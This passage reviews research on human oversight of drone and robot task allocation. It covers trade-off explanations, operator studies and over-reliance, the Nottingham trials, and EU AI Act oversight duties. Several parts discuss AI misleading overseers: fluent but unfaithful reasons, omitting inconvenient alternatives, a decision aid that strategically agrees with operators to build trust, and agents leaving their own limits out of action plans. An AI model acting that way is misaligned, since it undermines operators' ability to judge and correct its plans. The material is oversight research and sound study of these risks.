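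Much of the improvement probably came from giving remote operators fewer cases. Judging by the success rates, they handled about half the failures under random choice and about a third under the adaptive method. Even if they had been no more successful than under random choice, this alone would have raised the team's success rate from 69% to about 80%. The rest of the improvement came from giving them cases that suited them better.

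Random choice is also an easy method to beat. The remote operator could not move objects too large for the robot, so a simple rule that sent those cases to the local operator might have achieved some of the same gain, but the study didn't test one. The study also used only one robot, so no other robot had to wait while the two people dealt with a failure. The researchers chose the types of failure in advance. The result supports matching cases to people, but it doesn't show how well the method would work with a long queue or an unfamiliar problem.

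## Explaining trade-offs, and whether the operator's choice is real oversight

An operator who receives a request still has to find out what depends on the answer. If the two search drones ask only whether they may fly east and west, the operator can't tell that approving the request would leave the school group in the north without a search.

### What a trade-off explanation contains

A trade-off explanation describes what each available allocation gains and gives up compared with the others. A bare recommendation includes only one plan. A confidence score estimates how likely that plan is to be the best by the designer's scoring, so a plan can have a confidence score of 95% even if the operator would reject its priorities. An account of the network's internals might list the inputs that most influenced its output, such as the hiker's phone signal. This can help an engineer find a fault,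 but it doesn't show the operator who will have to wait.

Suppose the site left out of the first flight waits 50 minutes, and the people at each site are either all safe or all in danger. The rescue team estimates the risk at each site during those 50 minutes.

| Site left waiting | People there | Chance of an emergency | Expected number of people in danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| North (school group) | 12 | 3% | 0.36 |
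| East (hiker) | 1 | 30% | 0.30 |
| West (elderly couple) | 2 | 20% | 0.40 |

Leaving the west waiting is worse than leaving the north waiting on both measures, so the operator has two serious options. The explanation could read:

> The recommended plan is to search east and west now, while the north waits 50 minutes. The alternative is to search west and north now, while the east waits 50 minutes. This lowers the expected number of people in danger at the waiting site from 0.36 to 0.30, but raises the chance of an emergency there from 3% to 30%. The 3% is uncertain because it comes from a message the school group sent two hours ago. If the true figure is above 3.3%, the recommended plan has the highest expected number of people in danger of all three plans. A call to the group's leader could settle this.

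The message doesn't include which drone flies where, since a fixed rule settles that.

*Model-Driven Requirements for Humans-on-the-Loop Multi-UAV Missions* (Agrawal, Cleland-Huang and Steghöfer, 2020) presents a similar list, developed with firefighters and other users of rescue drones. According to this list, an explanation should include what the drone knew when it decided, what it decided, and a reason that a person can understand. A trade-off explanation also includes the rejected alternatives. Without them, the operator can disagree with a plan but has no other plan to choose.

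### How a planner computes the explanation

Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan (2020), in *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning*, generate these explanations by comparing the chosen plan with plans that do better on one objective. Their planner first gives every plan a cost, which is a weighted sum of its expected results:

cost = k₁Q₁ + k₂Q₂ + …

Each Q is the expected result on one objective, and each k is the weight the designer gives that objective. If both risk measures in the table have a weight of 1, the total risk of leaving the north waiting is 0.03 + 0.36 = 0.39. The total is 0.60 for leaving the east or the west waiting, so the planner recommends searching those two sites.

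The planner then takes the objectives one at a time. For objective i, it looks for a plan that improves on the chosen one by at least some amount δ, while keeping the cost on the other objectives as low as possible:

Qᵢ(alternative) ≤ Qᵢ(chosen) − δ

In the drone example, no plan has less than a 3% chance of an emergency at the waiting site, so the explanation states that the recommended plan is already the best on that measure. Only a plan that leaves the east waiting would lower the expected number of people in danger. A template then turns the difference between the two plans into a sentence stating what the alternative would improve, what it would make worse, and that the planner rated the exchange as not worthwhile. In an example by Sukkerd and colleagues, a robot rejects a route that is five minutes shorter because it would add 0.4 expected collisions.

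If δ is very small, the alternative may be almost the same as the chosen plan, and the operator learns little from comparing them. If δ is too large, there may be no alternative that qualifies. With δ at 0.1, for example, an alternative would have to bring the number of people in danger down to 0.26, and none does. Sukkerd and colleagues therefore let the planner miss the target at a penalty, so it would still find the plan with 0.30.

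This method produces at most one alternative per objective, however many plans there are. Ten drones and ten sites allow millions of assignments, but with three objectives the operator would see at most three alternatives. However, the planner selects them using its own weights, so an operator with very different priorities may never see the plan they would like best.

The planner also needs a separate prediction for each objective, which a policy network trained on one combined reward doesn't supply. Sukkerd and colleagues point to earlier work that splits the reward into named types and learns an estimate for each, though that work compares single actions instead of whole plans. A designer could also get the predictions by running the policy's proposal through a simulator. The resulting explanation might describe the plan's consequences correctly without showing why the network chose it.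 That gap would be serious for an engineer, but less so for an operator choosing between plans.

### Whether people judge plans better

Sukkerd and colleagues tested their explanations on 99 online participants. A robot had to deliver a package while limiting its travel time, its collisions and its intrusion into private areas. Each participant received a set of priorities, with prices such as $1 per second of travel time, and judged in three scenarios whether the robot's route was the best available. In half of all scenarios, the robot had planned with different priorities from the participant's. One group of 49 saw the route and its expected results, and the other 50 participants also saw one to three alternatives.

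The explanations multiplied the odds of a correct judgement by 3.8. Odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, so this does not mean that participants were right 3.8 times as often. Converting the fitted statistical model into probabilities gives these figures for a typical participant and question:

| | Correct without alternatives | Correct with alternatives |
|---|---|---|
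| Robot has the participant's priorities | 68% | 89% |
| Robot has different priorities | 44% | 75% |

Without the alternatives, participants did slightly worse than a coin flip when the robot was pursuing the wrong priorities, and they felt just as confident in those cases as in the others. This is a problem for any system that relies on operators to notice when they need more information.

The alternatives clearly helped people recognise a plan that didn't suit them, but the task was easier than a real operator's. Participants knew exactly how much each second and each collision counted against a plan, and could use a calculator to compare the totals. Few rescue coordinators could say exactly how much an extra minute's wait for a school group should count.

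*Why didn't you allocate this task to them?* (Zahedi, Sengupta and Kambhampati, 2020) describes a program that divides tasks among human teammates by simulating a negotiation in which everyone wants less work. Someone who finds the result unfair can propose a specific alternative. The program then continues the simulated negotiation from that proposal, using everyone's true costs, and shows that the outcome would leave the objector no better off than the original plan.

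In one study, 38 students judged allocations for cooking a restaurant meal and for a class project. Those who objected to an allocation rated three explanations from 1 to 5. The explanations were a bare assertion that teammates would reject the objector's proposal, a list of every cost, and the simulated negotiation.

| Explanation | Meal: understandable | Meal: convincing | Project: understandable | Project: convincing |
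|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare assertion | 4.5 | 2.3 | 4.4 | 2.8 |
| All the costs | 4.3 | 4.0 | 4.2 | 3.4 |
| Negotiation | 4.5 | 4.0 | 3.8 | 4.4 |

The complete list of costs was as convincing as the negotiation explanation for the three-task meal, but less convincing for the five-task project. In a second study, 40 graduate students saw only the negotiation explanation, and those who objected found it understandable and moderately convincing.

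These ratings come from a minority of a small sample, since most participants considered the allocations fair. They also measure persuasion rather than oversight. Zahedi and colleagues prove that their program can answer every objection if its cost information is correct. If the program has a cost wrong and the objector is right, it can refute the objection just as neatly. A study of oversight would need to include some bad allocations and count how many people still rejected them after reading the explanation.

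### Experiments with operators of several vehicles

Several experiments on assigning unmanned vehicles do include bad proposals. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016), a software agent recommended a first and a second plan for each mission. Outside information, such as the commander's intentions, made its first choice wrong in three of the eight missions. Participants used three versions of the display, showing the plan alone, the plan with reasons, or the plan with reasons and the agent's uncertainty. Their performance and trust rose as the display gave more information, without a heavier workload or slower responses.

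Bhaskara (2017), in *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency*, a review for the Australian defence department, gives more detail on these results. Participants correctly accepted 87% of the good proposals when they saw reasons, an improvement of 11% over seeing the plan alone. Also showing uncertainty raised this only to 89%. These figures alone don't measure oversight, because a person who accepted every proposal would score 100%.

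Bhaskara found five such studies, and more information did not always help. In one, an agent recommended rerouting a convoy because of dense fog. Operators performed worse when the message also gave the age of the fog report. The researchers thought the extra detail made the message ambiguous, because operators couldn't tell from it whether an hour-old report was still reliable.

A larger experiment tested the effect of reasons separately from that of confidence scores. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), 131 students each completed 200 missions, choosing between two vehicles with advice that was right 75% of the time. In half of the missions, they also saw which conditions the program had factored in and how these would affect each vehicle. With this information, students used the advice more accurately, decided faster and reported a lower workload.

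Some of the students also saw a label showing whether the program was "somewhat" or "highly" confident. The labels made no overall difference. When confidence was lower, students rejected more of both the wrong and the right advice, so the label made them more cautious but didn't help them tell wrong advice from right.

Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025) found in *Adaptable Automation Transparency* that letting operators choose the amount of detail made them no more accurate than a fixed setting. Giving operators this choice may therefore not spare designers from having to find the right amount.

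In these experiments the vehicles usually differed, and people decided which one suited a mission. The results therefore apply to choices with real consequences, such as which site has to wait, but not to ties between identical drones.

### How reasons can increase over-reliance

Explanations can lead operators to make more correct decisions while catching fewer mistakes. Suppose a planner makes 100 proposals, of which 75 are right. Without explanations, an operator accepts 80% of the right proposals and rejects 60% of the wrong ones, which makes 60 + 15 = 75 correct decisions. With explanations, the operator accepts 95% of the right proposals but rejects only 40% of the wrong ones. The number of correct decisions rises to about 81, but the operator accepts 15 wrong proposals instead of 10. If rejecting a right proposal does one unit of harm and accepting a wrong one does ten, total harm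 rises from 115 units to about 154.

*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* cites two earlier vehicle experiments in which fuller reasons made people more inclined to agree with the advice. Participants also became better at telling right advice from wrong, but mostly because they accepted more of the right advice. In a third experiment it cites, fuller reasons led people to reject fewer of the wrong proposals and made them worse at telling right proposals from wrong ones.

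Gagan Bansal and colleagues reported a similar problem in 2021, in three tasks where people worked with an AI about as accurate as they were. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendations, whether right or wrong, and people did no better with explanations than with the recommendations alone. But those tasks involved judging texts, and the explanations supported particular answers instead of comparing the consequences of different plans. Participants in Sukkerd and colleagues' experiment saw what they would gain by refusing, and became much better at rejecting unsuitable routes. The format of an explanation may therefore matter as much as whether there is one, though no experiment has compared the two formats on the same allocation task.

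Language models add the risk that a stated reason isn't the real one. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2026), a report by multi-agent systems researchers, warns that a fluent reason can make people more likely to accept a recommendation even if the reason doesn't faithfully give its basis. A model's written reasoning can leave out factors that influenced its answer. Figures that an operator can check, such as how long each site will wait, offer some protection against misleading reasons, but less against a model that leaves out an inconvenient alternative.

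A system can also gain an operator's trust by agreeing with the operator. *A Predictive Autonomous Decision Aid for Calibrating Human-Autonomy Reliance* (Heintzman and Williams, 2021) describes a program that helps assign tasks to search teams. The operator first picks a task privately, then sees the program's suggestion and may switch. When the program estimates that the operator is ready to rely on it, it suggests the best task. Otherwise it suggests the task it predicts the operator picked, to build trust for later.

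In their model, the operator's belief B about the program's ability changes after each agreement by

b₁(C − B) + b₂(1 − B)

Here C is the program's true ability, and b₁ and b₂ set how strongly evidence and agreement affect the operator's belief. If the program kept agreeing, B would settle at (b₁C + b₂)/(b₁ + b₂). With C at 0.6 and equal values of b₁ and b₂, the operator would come to believe the ability was 0.8.

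Heintzman and Williams refuse to overstate the program's ability directly, because they want reliance to be appropriate. Yet in their model, strategic agreement has the same effect as overstating it. They report better results than with a program that always repeats the operator's predicted choice, but they tested their program only on simulated operators built from records of people choosing between gambles. The most useful part of the design for oversight is that the operator chooses before seeing the suggestion, and can then investigate if the two differ.

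### The Nottingham trials

Fischer, Greenhalgh and colleagues studied task allocation in an outdoor game on a university campus (*In-the-loop or on-the-loop?*). Players had to rescue targets from a spreading cloud of imaginary radiation. Each target needed two players with the right roles, such as a soldier and a transporter. A planning program chose the pairs and their targets, while coordinators at a headquarters watched on a map.

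In the first trial, the program sent assignments straight to the players, and headquarters could intervene only by text message. In the second, headquarters had to approve each assignment and could edit it first. Each trial had two games.

| Measure | Program sends assignments directly | Headquarters approves them |
|---|---|---|
| Assignments sent | 51 | 39 |
| Accepted by players | 47% | 77% |
| Completed | 42% | 72% |
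| Targets saved | 71.8% | 70% |

Acceptance and completion improved greatly in the second trial, but the teams saved the same share of targets. One likely reason is that the program in the first trial made a new plan whenever players finished or rejected a task. It therefore issued many assignments that interrupted other work, which lowered the completion rate even when players still saved their original target. The second trial also had different players and a better phone display, so human approval may not explain all of the difference.

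The players' refusals showed that reassignment disrupted them in a way the program didn't account for. They followed 91% of instructions that kept a pair together, 50% of those that split a pair after a task, and 22% of those that interrupted a task. The program minimised walking distance and treated partners as interchangeable, but players who were split up had to leave one partner and find another. A trade-off explanation from this program would also have left out this disruption, because it can compare plans only on the objectives that the designer supplied.

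Headquarters sometimes corrected the program using information the program lacked. In one case, the program tried to reassign two players who were already on their way to a target because they hadn't both pressed "accept". A coordinator understood from the map what had happened and told the program to keep the existing assignment.

In another intervention, a coordinator called the opening plan "stupid" and replaced three of its four targets with ones close to the radiation cloud, planning to collect the most distant targets first. Only one of the three new assignments succeeded, and two players "died" in the cloud. The program had not explained its own plan or warned about the coordinator's. Fischer and colleagues suggest that the program could simulate an edited plan and show the likely outcome before headquarters confirms it.

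Headquarters approved 34 of the program's 45 proposals without editing them. This was often sensible, and in one game the coordinators had agreed on the next target before the program proposed it. In other cases they approved quickly without discussion and split up teams unnecessarily. The approval rate alone doesn't distinguish these cases.

### What makes a choice oversight

Suppose the drones send the operator their explanation and launch the recommended plan if they get no answer within 60 seconds. Whether the operator has real control then depends on several conditions.

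The operator needs the authority to refuse, so a refusal must change what the drones do. In the first Nottingham trial, players carried out only 5 of headquarters' 16 instructions about tasks and teams, so the coordinators supervised without much control. The drone operator would also have little control if pressing "reject" only made the planner submit the same plan again, or if the drones launched anyway when the minute ended. The request should offer the alternative as a second button and let the operator keep the drones on the pad.

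Sixty seconds may be enough to read the message but not to phone the school group's leader. The operator can then agree with the 3% estimate, on which the recommendation depends, but can't check it. Tatasciore and Loft, in *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, gave people either 25 or 12 seconds to accept or reject a vehicle assignment. People used the advice less accurately when they had 12 seconds. More detailed explanations helped at both speeds but did not make up for the lost time.

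The clock also has to start when the operator opens the request. In the earlier queueing example with 40 agents, about 72% of requests would still be unresolved after 60 seconds if expired ones stayed in the queue.

Relevant information includes what the agents don't know. In a river rescue described by Agrawal and colleagues, a drone must decide whether to request a flotation device for someone in the water. A person watching the video may notice that branches would block the delivery, or know that the rescue boat is closer than the drone estimated. A good request would list the assumptions behind the plan, so that the operator can correct one without redoing the whole calculation.

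Agents may also fail to pass on what they do know. In *Finishing the Task Is Not Enough*, Bai, Ding and Taylor (2026) gave GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 simulated hospital tasks that became harder in stages. At each stage, the models wrote an action plan, including the messages they would send, and a separate assessment of the situation. At the hardest stage, they mentioned a limit on their own abilities in 62 of 120 assessments but in only 34 of 120 action plans. An operator who received only the plan could miss the agent's main reason for needing help.

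Competence means the ability to recognise a bad plan and find a better one. The coordinator who sent players towards the radiation had authority and a full map, but still made the plan worse. Organisations can't measure this skill from approval rates. If a planner is right 95% of the time, an expert who catches every mistake approves 95% of its proposals. So does someone who rejects one proposal in twenty at random, but that person catches only 5% of the mistakes. Planting known errors in training exercises, much as the vehicle experiments do, would show which operators can catch them.

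*A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* (Cheng and Cheng, 2026) suggests a way to reduce supervision over time: repeated approval of similar actions may show that a system can safely automate them. But repeated approval may also mean that operators have stopped reading the requests. Approvals are stronger evidence that automation is safe if the operators also caught planted errors during the same period.

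Finally, the default should not settle the disputed question. If the recommended plan launches whenever the operator is too busy to answer, the planner decides whether the school group waits. Both serious options search the west, so one drone could fly west immediately, starting half the work, while the other waits for the operator to choose north or east.

The second drone can't wait forever, so it still needs a fallback, such as a ranking of sites that the operator approved before launch. Agrawal and colleagues use another default for sightings. A drone that finds a possible victim can start tracking while it asks a person for confirmation, because tracking is easy to stop if the sighting is wrong. A 30-minute search of the wrong site is much harder to undo.

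### The duty in European law

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires designers to make high-risk systems that people can oversee effectively. Those overseeing a system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Article 26 adds that organisations using such systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

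These requirements cover most of the conditions above, but the Act sets no minimum time for a decision and no maximum number of agents per person. If a request gives the operator one minute to decide, its lawfulness would therefore depend on whether one minute is enough for effective oversight in that situation, even if the request includes a working override and a clear explanation.

The Act's list of high-risk uses includes systems that dispatch emergency services or prioritise calls, which could cover the search drones. It also includes systems that assign work to employees based on their behaviour or personal traits. Dividing shelves among warehouse robots isn't on the list. The Act also exempts systems used only for military purposes, and many of the vehicle experiments are intended for military settings.

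The Act originally scheduled these duties to begin on 2 August 2026 for most high-risk systems. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest for the listed uses, and until August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety rules.

### Whether one person can supervise a large group

Some researchers doubt that one person can follow many agents. *Agent Transparency for Intelligent Target Identification* (2017) cites a 2010 estimate that one operator can manage about four or five unmanned vehicles, even with substantial automation such as autopilots. Bhaskara says the risks of going further include losing track of the situation, trusting the automation too much and losing the skills needed to take over. Mirsky and colleagues add that passing a decision to a person doesn't help if that person lacks the context, time or expertise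 to make it.

Agents may also need human help most when people are busiest. In Bai and colleagues' experiment, at the easiest stage, none of the 120 action plans depended on a human to complete the main task. At the hardest stage, 88 did, and 102 asked for an urgent response. The later stages also described staffing problems and queues, so these requests would have reached people who were already busy. The experiment used single simulated agents, and a whole fleet would send more requests.

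The case for selective supervision is that nobody needs to follow every agent. Cheng and Cheng propose involving people only when an action carries high risk, the agent is unsure or a rule requires it, and sending each request to someone with the right role. In Agrawal and colleagues' work, operators set goals and change which actions the drones may take without asking permission. For example, an operator could make one decision requiring a whole fleet to get confirmation of every sighting in weather the vision system was not trained on.

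Interchangeable agents make this easier. If 50 identical drones must choose among 60 sites, the operator mainly needs to know which ten sites will wait, for how long, and which of them could replace a site on the current plan, and doesn't need to examine all 50 assignments. The old limit of four or five vehicles is weak evidence about this job because it comes from people who managed individual vehicles. But the list of waiting sites will be misleading if the drones are no longer interchangeable, for instance when only some have enough charge to reach the farthest sites.

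Under selective supervision, operators see only the cases that the system escalates, so they don't see the mistakes of agents that are wrong but confident. Better explanations can't fix this, but operators can look for such mistakes by checking a random sample of the decisions that agents made alone. Suppose a fleet makes 1,000 decisions an hour and escalates 20 of them. If 1% of the other 980 are wrong and operators check 1% of those 980 at random, they will find about one mistake every ten hours, out of nearly 100.

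Random checks come too late for most of the people affected. They are more useful for finding faults in the policy, because identical agents tend to repeat one another's mistakes. One drone's wrong decision can lead an engineer to a fault that all the drones share, and the operator can restrict the whole fleet until someone corrects it.
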